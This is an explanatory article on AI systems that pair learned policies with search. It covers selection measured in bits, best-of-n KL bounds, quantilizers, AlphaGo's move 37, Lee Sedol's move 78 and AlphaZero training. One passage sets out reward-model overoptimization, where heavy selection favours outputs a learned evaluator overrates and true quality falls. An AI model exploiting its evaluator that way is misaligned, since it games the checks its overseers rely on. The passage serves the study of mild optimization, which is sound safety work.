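# AI search systems that find results their own base policies rated improbable

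## Learned policies, search and the arithmetic of improbable results

Several well-known results in artificial intelligence came from programs that combine a neural network with a search. The network has learned, from examples or practice, which moves, lines of code or proof steps are worth trying. The search tries many of them, evaluates where they lead and keeps the best. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built most of the commonly cited systems: AlphaGo and AlphaZero for board games, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve for writing programs that solve mathematical problems, and AlphaProof for formal proofs. General language models have since produced such results too, usually by making many attempts at one problem, with some way of sorting the good from the bad.

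Some of these systems found results that their own networks rated as very unlikely. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the network alone would almost never have produced it. How much of such a result to credit to the search depends on how many options the system tried, how it scored them, and what people had built into it beforehand. The same question matters to AI safety researchers who want agents to stay close to behaviour that people already trust, because such agents will miss valuable discoveries if those require departing far from it.

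### A proposer and a checker

Suppose the task is to find a two-digit divisor of 8,051. One program proposes numbers, and another checks whether each one divides 8,051 evenly. Only two proposals, 83 and 97, would succeed.

The base policy is the set of probabilities the proposer assigns to all the numbers it might propose, before any checking. A number's prior is the probability the base policy assigns to it. The dividing program is the evaluator. Search means generating proposals and testing them (in a game, it also means looking ahead through the replies to a move), and selection means keeping whatever the evaluator scores highest.

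An untrained proposer picks evenly among the 90 two-digit numbers, two of which divide 8,051, so each proposal has a 1 in 45 chance of success. Now suppose the proposer has learned that even numbers and numbers ending in 5 never divide a number like 8,051. That leaves 36 candidates and raises the chance per proposal to 1 in 18. The evaluator and the answer are the same, but learning has narrowed the candidates before the first draw.

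The evaluator in this example never makes mistakes. A proof checker comes close to that, as does a program that measures the size of a mathematical construction. AlphaGo had to rely partly on a value network, whose learned estimate of who will win from a given position can be wrong.

### Bits and draws

The usual measure of this kind of improbability comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It adds up the probabilities that an unoptimized process would give to every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that sum. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. The chance of doing at least that well is 1 in 4, or 2 bits. The measure uses a logarithm because the probabilities can be extremely small; randomly shuffling the letters of a book would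 take far more than a trillion attempts to match Shakespeare.

When the unoptimized process is a base policy, the figure is the number of bits of selection. A chance of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 13.3 bits, and 1 in a million to 19.9. Finding a divisor takes 5.5 bits with the blind proposer above and 4.2 with the educated one, so learning reduced the selection required by 1.3 bits.

The words "at least as good" affect the calculation. The number 83 has a prior of 1 in 90 under the blind proposer, which would be 6.5 bits, but finding it takes only 5.5 bits of selection because 97 would have served equally well. An option's prior therefore sets only an upper limit on the selection involved. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 represents 13.3 bits only if the base policy had no likelier move that was just as good.

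Bits of improbability convert into numbers of attempts. If each independent draw succeeds with probability p, then n draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 1/n and n is large, this is about 0.37, so 10,000 draws have about a 63% chance of containing at least one 1-in-10,000 result. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 draws, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000. Each further bit doubles the number of draws needed, so sampling is practical for a 10-bit result, which takes on the order of a thousand draws, but not for a 60-bit result, which takes on the order of 10¹⁸.

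### How far best-of-n moves from its base

The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n independent samples from the base policy and returns the one that scores highest. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, the company's question-answering model that browsed the web, beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. However, the model also viewed many more web pages over the 64 attempts.

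Best-of-n is a new policy whose probabilities differ from those of its base, and the KL divergence measures the difference. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

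and the derivation is short. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's probability that scores no higher. A single draw has a rank spread evenly over that interval. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The old density was 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n draws the average of log u is −1/n, and the formula follows.

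For n = 10,000, the formula gives 9.21 − 1.00, or about 8.2 nats (11.8 bits). This is less than 13.3 bits because a fixed budget of 10,000 draws may not produce a result from the top ten-thousandth. OpenAI notes that if a system keeps drawing until it gets a result in the target set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability, which here is the full 13.3 bits.

| Draws (n) | log₂ n | Formula, in nats | Formula, in bits |
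| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

The derivation assumes that no outputs tie in rank and that no single output has a probability above zero. Real language models break these assumptions because they have a finite vocabulary and produce some answers repeatedly. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, which is 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

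They also showed that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With 10,000 draws and no output likelier than 1 in 10 billion, that is about 0.02 nats. Long programs and proofs will often meet this condition, because any exact text is so unlikely. A single move in a board game cannot meet it, because with a few hundred legal moves, at least one must have a prior of at least a few tenths of a percent. If the best move has a prior of 1 in 10,000, a million draws will almost always return it. The true divergence is then 9.2 nats, but the formula gives 12.8.

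Best-of-n can never make an output more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw, because the output must first appear among the n draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the KL bound to the Rényi divergences. In this family, a larger parameter α gives more weight to the outputs whose probability rose most. The extended bound equals the KL bound above at α = 1 and becomes log n as α goes to infinity, which is the cruder n-fold limit in logarithmic form.

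### One unlikely step, or many likely ones

A result can be improbable because one step is unlikely, as with a strange move in an otherwise normal game, or because it takes many steps, even if each is likely. If the base policy gives each correct step of a 100-step proof a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts. That is 15.2 bits, which makes the proof less probable than the 1-in-10,000 move.

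If the evaluator can judge only finished proofs, the system needs about 38,000 complete attempts on average, or 3.8 million steps. If the evaluator can check each step, the system redraws only the steps that fail and needs 111 draws on average. Both methods find the same proof, with the same low probability under the base policy. If each correct step is also the one the base policy rates most probable, always taking the most probable step yields the proof on the first attempt without an evaluator. Checking each step does not make it easier to find a single step with a prior of 1 in 10,000, because that step has no smaller parts to check. The system must either draw thousands of candidates for that step or have some other reason to try it.

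For long outputs, it is also important to count every result that is "at least as good", not just the one the search found. Any particular 100-step proof is improbable, even the most ordinary one. If a thousand different proofs would work and each has a 1-in-38,000 chance, the base policy finds one about every 38 attempts, which leaves only about 5 bits of selection to explain.

### Improbable under which distribution

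These figures are meaningful only relative to a specified probability distribution. Yudkowsky gives the example of a solution that is obvious to a person but very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. For the person, it involves almost no optimization, because human intelligence has already concentrated probability on it. The same applies to learned policies. The same move can be very unlikely as human play, unlikely for a network before training, and that network's first choice after training. A statement such as "the model rated it at 1 in 10,000" therefore needs to specify the model and its stage of training.

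Training in effect supplies bits of optimization before the search begins. Yudkowsky remarks that Deep Blue's programmers had to optimize the chess computer only once, while the machine had to optimize each game afresh. When a network has trained on millions of games, much of the work is done before its search starts, and a count of the options it examines during one game leaves that work out.

The evaluator can also contain information acquired before the search, so counting samples from the base policy can greatly overestimate how much search is needed. Suppose a position has 250 legal moves and the best one has a prior of 1 in 10,000. A program that drew moves from the base policy would need about 10,000 draws to have a decent chance of seeing it. A program that lists all the legal moves and scores each one once needs only 250 evaluations, yet its choice is still 13.3 bits away from the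 base policy. Those bits came from the evaluator's ability to recognize the move, which it acquired in training if it is a trained network.

A learned evaluator makes mistakes, though, and heavy selection favors outputs that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one reward model in place of human judgment and training a second on its labels. Optimizing too hard against the second can lower the score from the first. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically use reinforcement learning to move a model a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, a distance that best-of-n would reach at n of about 60,000. The KL divergence therefore measures how much optimization has taken place, but whether the optimization helped depends on the evaluator.

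### Mild optimizers and quantilizers

That failure is one motive for the idea of a mild optimizer, an agent that improves on a trusted distribution of behaviour, called its base distribution, by a limited amount and then stops. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the aim as "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

The best-developed version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with AI risk. A quantilizer ranks the actions in its base distribution by expected score, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that the base could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. With q = 0.1, the agent draws from the top tenth. At q = 1 it imitates the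 base, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions the base contains. The draw has to be random because a rule of "take anything good enough" would permit the most extreme action every time, whereas a quantilizer takes it only rarely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal definition of quantilization, which implies that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Taylor's guarantee about expected cost rests on this cap. Best-of-n has the same cap with n in place of 1/q, so the two methods are directly comparable. In bits, the cap is log₂(1/q), which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01, the smallest value in Carey's experiments on simulated control tasks and a pinball game. Smaller values of q are mathematically possible, and the choice depends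 on how far the designer trusts the base policy and the evaluator.

Whether the discoveries of AlphaGo and its successors needed more selection than a mild optimizer is allowed depends on the base distribution. If the base is human play, they seem to have needed more. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play a 1-in-10,000 move at most once in a hundred tries, and it would need a q of 0.0001 or less to play the move reliably. If the base is the trained system's own policy, the same move might need very little selection, but the difficulty would then be whether anyone has grounds to trust that policy.

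## AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo won game 1. In game 2 it played black and placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, in a largely open area on the right side.

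The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down toward the edge. Players usually make shoulder hits on the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth, as AlphaGo did, lets the opponent take more territory along the side. Cade Metz of Wired described the reaction in *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). One commentator called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a while and then took nearly 15 minutes to choose a reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then become an adviser to the team. He said he had never seen a human play the move.

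AlphaGo won the game, which lasted nearly five hours, and went on to win the match 4–1. American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo's evaluation had indicated a win from about the midway point, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) credits move 37, a "single creative play", with showing that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

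### The 1-in-10,000 figure

David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, had no more insight into move 37 than anyone else during the game. Afterwards he looked up the calculations behind it. He told Metz that AlphaGo computes the probability that a human would make each possible play and uses it to guide which moves it considers. Metz reported that the probability for move 37 was one in ten thousand. This figure is round and second-hand, and DeepMind does not seem to have published the calculation.

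The figure is an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, not of how good the move was. AlphaGo must have rated the move highly, or it would have played something else. Metz took the figure to mean that no professional would make the move, but the network that produced it was not trained specifically on professionals' games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it on 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. More than a third of these were handicap games, in which the weaker player gets extra stones at the start. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) restates the figure as the share of human players who would have chosen the move, which is fair if that means strong players on KGS.

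A probability this low is also hard to check. The network's first choice matched the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen in training, but that does not show whether humans play the moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 once in 10,000 times.

Thirty-six stones had been played before move 37, so if neither player had captured any, 325 points were empty. Someone choosing among them at random would have picked AlphaGo's move with probability 1 in 325, about 30 times the probability the network gave for a human playing it. The move's improbability was therefore 8.3 bits under random choice and 13.3 bits under the trained policy. Learning from human games had made the move less probable by 5 bits, whereas learning made the right answers more probable in the divisor example. Whatever led AlphaGo to play the move had to overcome the policy's low prior for it.

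### The networks and the tree search

The base policy in the 2016 paper was a 13-layer neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. It was trained to predict the next move a human played in about 30 million positions. The best earlier program predicted 44.4% of moves correctly on the same kind of test.

DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training raised the probability of the moves it had made in games it won. It beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Yet the search worked better with priors from the original, so AlphaGo kept using that network, which predicted human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose from a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.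 In a 2017 documentary quoted by IT Brew, Silver said of move 37 that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide", and the original network was that guide.

The stronger copy was useful for training the value network, which estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, but it memorized their results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took only one position from each. The training error was then 0.226, and the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

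AlphaGo also judged positions using rollouts, which quickly play the game to the end and record who won. The policy that chooses moves during rollouts needs 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the main policy network, but it is much worse at predicting human moves.

Monte Carlo tree search ties these parts together. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one, by running a very large number of simulations. Each simulation goes through these steps:

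1. From the current position, the program follows moves down through the tree it has built so far. At every position it takes the move with the highest score under a selection rule, which the next part explains.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, it evaluates the position there. It gives equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout.
3. It passes the result back to every move on the path, updating how many simulations have gone through the move and how they turned out on average.
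4. Once a move at the edge has had more than about 40 visits, the program adds the position it leads to, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves available there.

When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. According to Silver and colleagues, this is less sensitive to outliers than playing the move with the highest average value. AlphaGo then keeps the part of the tree below that move, discards the rest, and keeps searching while the opponent thinks.

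### How an unlikely move gets examined

At each position in the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, n is the number of times simulations have visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves at that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and it was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

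The second term is an exploration bonus. It is largest for moves with high priors and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's own visits increase. A move with no visits has no average result, Q, so the program needs a default. The 2016 paper starts every new move with zero visits and zero total value, which leaves the average undefined. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the later paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, sets Q to 0 for such moves and describes the selection step as almost identical to the earlier one. On this scale 0 means an even chance of winning. The default puts an untried move at little disadvantage in an even game, but at a real one when AlphaGo is well ahead and the moves it has already tried all average well above 0.

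In a position with 100,000 visits, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.16. Its value starts at 0, so its score is also about 0.16, the same as that of a well-explored move with a 58% chance of winning. The well-explored move's own bonus is negligible: with a prior of 0.3 and 60,000 visits, it is below 0.01. If the best familiar move has an estimated chance of winning below 58%, the search will try the unlikely one by this point.

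| Total visits (N) | Bonus of an untried move with P = 0.0001 | Winning chance a familiar move needs to stay ahead | Bonus after 9 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.05 |

AlphaGo could run more than 100,000 rollouts for a single move. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts per second for each processor thread on an empty board, so a machine with 48 processors would pass that total in a few seconds. AlphaGo typically spent about a minute on a move against Lee.

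Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, doubted that the search had to consider the move, because she found nothing in the AlphaGo paper to suggest that every legal move gets evaluated at least once. The paper has no explicit rule requiring this, but its formula has nearly the same effect. While a move is untried, the denominator of its bonus stays at 1 and √N keeps growing, so the bonus must eventually exceed any rival's score. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, a minute of searching was probably long enough for this to happen.

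The example leaves out a step that makes the search even more likely to try the move early. The search first adjusts the policy network's probabilities with a temperature parameter of 0.67, which the paper writes as an exponent. If that means raising each probability to the power 0.67 and rescaling them to add up to 1, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would enter the search with a prior nearer 1 in 1,000. Its bonus would then reach 0.16 after about 1,000 visits. It is unclear whether the number Silver looked up came from before or after this adjustment.

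The exploration bonus can lead the search to examine a move, but it shrinks too quickly to get the move played. It halves after one visit and falls to a tenth of its original value after nine. To collect more visits than any other move, move 37 needed a better average result, which had to come from the value network and the rollouts.

### What each component contributed

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, each with five seconds per move on a single machine. They rated playing strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 230 points higher than an opponent wins 79% of games. Fan Hui's rating at the time was 2,908, and the best commercial Go program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929.

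| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes (no search) | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Without look-ahead, the policy network played decently but was far weaker than Crazy Stone. Adding search with both evaluators raised its rating by almost 1,400 Elo points. The two evaluators also seem to have compensated for each other's errors, since the full version won at least 95% of its games against every version that lacked one of them.

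Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing either evaluator did. Versions without the network still had priors from a much simpler model of human moves. The policy network therefore contributed the most to AlphaGo's strength over whole games, even though it was the least helpful component for finding move 37. A prior that steers the search away from hundreds of bad moves in every position will occasionally steer it away from a good one.

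More search also made AlphaGo stronger. At two seconds per move, going from 1 search thread to 40 raised the single-machine version's Elo rating from 2,203 to 2,890, and distributing the search over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs raised it to 3,140.

These are averages over many games, so they can't show what any single move depended on. They also don't include a version that scores every legal move once with the value network and plays the highest-scoring one, which would be the most informative version for move 37. The "value network only" version in the table still ran a tree search.

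### Whether the move needed deep search

AlphaGo could have scored each of the 325 possible moves once with its value network in about one second. This assumes roughly 3 milliseconds per position, the policy network's speed, since the two networks have nearly the same design. If move 37 would have scored highest, the tree search only confirmed the value network's initial evaluation. But the network may have rated the position after move 37 as ordinary, in which case AlphaGo came to prefer the move only by searching many moves further.

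Bailey attributes the move to the value network. She reasons that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its low prior, and that this value must have come from the value network, which learned from self-play, because the rollout policy had learned from human games. But she understates what rollouts can do. A rollout starts after the stone is on the board, so the rollout policy only has to continue from there with ordinary moves. If Black then wins more often than usual, the rollouts will give a high value to a move that the rollout policy itself would almost never choose. A high average for move 37 is also consistent with deep search, because the average includes the value network's estimates of positions far below the move in the tree.

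Her conclusion has some indirect support. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) credit the value network with AlphaGo's skill at judging influence (the effect of a group of stones on the area around it), because the network takes in the whole board at once. This skill should matter for a shoulder hit in open space, which trades territory for influence. But Baker and Fan discuss other games and don't mention this one.

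For a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published a board map of the value network's score for every possible next move, before any look-ahead. Next to it they put maps of the policy network's probabilities, the averages from the search and the share of simulations that went to each move. A similar set for move 37 would settle most of the question, although the move would be blank on the policy map, which shows only probabilities above 0.1%. No published record appears to contain such a set. DeepMind released commentaries on all five games in September 2016, and American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that they include AlphaGo's real-time assessments. If those are the program's estimates after its search, they don't show how much the search changed the value network's initial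 score.

The 2016 paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, but a newer version played in Seoul. Silver and colleagues listed the differences a year later in the AlphaGo Zero paper. The Seoul version had larger networks, with 256 feature maps per layer instead of 192, and DeepMind trained them for longer. It ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. (Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* also repeats a press figure of 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, which may come from the 2016 paper, since it matches the largest configuration tested there.) In a later tournament, the Seoul version rated 3,739 and the earlier one 3,144. The constants in the worked example come from the earlier version, and DeepMind may have changed them for the Seoul match.

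The value network's training had also changed. In the older version, it learned from games that the policy network played against itself without search. For the Seoul match, DeepMind trained it on fast games played by the full AlphaGo system, including search, and repeated the procedure several times. So even if the value network could have singled out move 37 without search, part of that ability would have come from searches AlphaGo ran during training. AlphaGo Zero later used search to train its policy as well.

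### A later engine's verdict

Commentators in 2016 had no stronger player to consult about the move. KataGo, an open-source program, has since become one. In *Go Lives*, Lantz discusses a match in which KataGo gave Shin Jinseo, the top human player, a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed, had no doubt the program was superhuman.

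AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, which would have played the same move as AlphaGo, but only after another exchange (a move by Black and an answer by White). The published note doesn't give KataGo's winning percentages or how long it searched, so we can't tell how much the exchange mattered.

KataGo's first choice in the position was a different move, which bears on the improbability. If humans often play that move, the base policy would have found something equally good much more easily than 1 in 10,000 suggests. However, if the exchange is good only because the shoulder hit follows it, the surprising move is still necessary and just comes two moves later. The verdict supports the claim that AlphaGo found a strong move that people overlooked more than it supports the claim that no other move would have worked.

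### Move 78 in game 4

AlphaGo's policy rated Lee's move 78 in game 4 about as improbable as move 37 in game 2. Lee was playing White and had lost the first three games. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4. Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two of Black's, near the center of the board. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after 180 moves. It was using the same networks that had produced move 37. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a developer said during the game 2 broadcast that the same version would play the entire match.

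The probability for Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 has a weaker source than the one for move 37. Several players, including Solomon, discussed the wedge on a Go forum in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. Another player, Uberdude, wrote that Hassabis had said in an interview that AlphaGo gave the move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude assumed, but did not know, that the number came from the policy network.

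A low prior could leave AlphaGo unprepared because the search applies the selection rule to the opponent's replies as well as to its own moves. While AlphaGo was choosing move 77 and earlier moves, the wedge was one of a few hundred possible replies deeper in the tree. Its bonus was tiny, with fewer total visits to enlarge it, so few simulations would have tried it. AlphaGo keeps its earlier analysis of the move the opponent plays. After an expected reply it starts with many simulations, but after the wedge it would have started with almost none. Uberdude suggested that this made its reading of the position much weaker than normal.

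That can't be the whole explanation, because the wedge's prior no longer mattered once the move was on the board. AlphaGo could then search directly from the new position, and it took its usual minute or so, according to a chart of move times linked by another poster, yoyoma. It still chose the wrong reply. Solomon argued that a different move next to the wedge would have left Lee worse off, so the game was probably not yet lost. Hassabis wrote during the match that the mistake came at move 79 and that AlphaGo didn't detect it until around move 87. As yoyoma pointed out, if AlphaGo's evaluation stayed wrong through several more turns of searching, a few extra minutes at move 79 would probably not have helped.

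The rules for using time did not help either. The program in the 2016 paper extends its search when the most-visited move differs from the move with the best average value, not when the opponent plays an unexpected move. AlphaGo did slow down at move 87, about when its estimate of the game changed.

Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who had placed AlphaGo's stones in the match, discussed the failure in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. wineandgolover started a forum thread about it, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, where yoyoma posted notes from a video of the talk. Huang offered two possible causes: the horizon effect, in which the correct answer lies too deep in the tree for the search to reach, and a weakness in the value network, which might have been trained on too few similar positions. He did not decide between them, but he said that the latest version had fixed the problem and now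 found the right reply.

The notes suggest that DeepMind fixed the problem mostly by training the program further. If so, the fault probably lay in what the networks had learned. That doesn't rule out the horizon effect, because further training can reduce that too. Better priors direct more simulations to the lines that matter, so the search follows them deeper, and a better value network can recognize trouble several moves earlier. The evaluators, which had corrected a poor prior at move 37, were wrong after move 78, and the search did not correct them for several turns.

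## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, whose policies learned from their own search

AlphaGo's search never changed its policy network. If a search found a strong move that the network had rated at 1 in 10,000, the network would give it the same rating the next time the position came up. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, trained its network to predict the moves that its own search picked, so a discovery in one round of training changed the network's move probabilities for the next. The network began with random weights, and its training used no human games. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

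### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network with two outputs: a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. It has no rollouts. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe this cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. For every move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, with the network's move probabilities as priors and its win estimate as the evaluator.
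2. The search turns its visit counts into new move probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a game the program draws its move at random from these, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most-visited move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position together with the search's probabilities and the final result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its win estimates come closer to the results.
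5. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of 25,000 games.

The quantity that training minimizes is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the network's own probability for that move. The middle term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to predict, without searching, the probabilities that 1,600 simulations would produce. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone, so imitating it improves the network and gives the next search better priors and value estimates.

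DeepMind still gave the program the rules, a scoring method, the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, and a network design borrowed from image recognition. The company also tuned the search settings using a preliminary run.

### How a rare move becomes a likely one

The training loop can raise a move's probability only if the search visits the move, and 1,600 simulations are too few to reach most moves with a prior of 1 in 10,000. With AlphaGo's exploration constant of 5, such a move's exploration bonus reaches only 0.02 by the end of the search.

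DeepMind dealt with this by adding noise before each self-play search. The program replaces the priors in the current position with a mixture of 75% network priors and 25% random numbers. The random part falls mostly on about ten moves, which differ from one search to the next. On a nearly empty board, the settings in the paper imply that any given move gets a prior above 1% in roughly one search out of 50. The search will then examine the move, though it can still reject it.

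As an invented example, suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 1 in 10,000, and noise leads the search to try it in one of 50 searches, where it gets 30% of the visits. Averaged over all 50, that is 0.6% of the visits. A network trained to match this average would give the move a probability of 0.6%, which is 60 times higher than before and high enough for later searches to try it without noise. The average in the next round then rises towards 30%. In practice, the network rarely sees the same position twice after the opening, so it has to apply what it learned from similar ones. Random noise gets the move searched, the evaluator's high estimate leads the search to visit it more, and training raises the probability the network gives it.

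The paper's record of joseki, the standard corner sequences, shows moves gaining and losing favor in this way. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals. The program later switched to a previously unknown variation. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late.

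AlphaGo Zero's final policy still often agreed with human players. Its largest network predicted 51.3% of professionals' moves in a test set without having seen a human game, while a network of the same design that DeepMind trained on human games predicted 54.3%. Yet a program using the self-taught network beat one using the human-trained network within 24 hours of training.

### The network alone and with search

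DeepMind ran a tournament at five seconds per move that included AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which simply plays the move it rates most probable.

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
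| AlphaGo Zero, raw network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below the program that had beaten the European champion using tree search and 176 GPUs. That earlier program's policy network was rated only 1,517 without search, so AlphaGo Zero's policy alone had most of the playing strength that had previously required search.

Search still added 2,130 points. Taken literally, a gap that large means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, although this figure is an extrapolation from games between closer opponents, not a direct measurement. In the 2016 tests, adding search and evaluators to the policy network had added about 1,400 points. The hardware differed, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that a better policy made search less useful in Go.

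Some of the improvement came from the network design rather than the training loop. In a separate experiment, DeepMind trained four network designs on the same self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's strength, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

The raw network also owed its strength to search, which had been done during training. Calling it a "network without search" means only that it does no further search when it plays. The 40-day training run produced 29 million games, which required about 9 trillion simulations if a game lasts about 200 moves.

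### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, simplified AlphaGo Zero's training loop. AlphaZero updates one network continually and always generates games with the latest version, without first testing it against an older one. It does not use the symmetries of the Go board, because chess and shogi lack them, and it takes draws into account. Each self-play search used 800 simulations. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. It used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate these games.

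The trained programs then played 100-game matches at one minute per move. Their opponents were the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and in Go the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | AlphaZero, positions per second | Opponent, positions per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 80,000 | 70 million |
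| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 40,000 | 35 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 16,000 | – |

In chess and shogi, AlphaZero examined almost 900 times fewer positions than its opponents. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which concentrates the search on promising lines. But the number of positions is a poor measure of computing effort, because AlphaZero ran a large neural network on specialized chips for each position, while Stockfish, its chess opponent, at the time evaluated positions with a quick weighted sum of hand-designed features.

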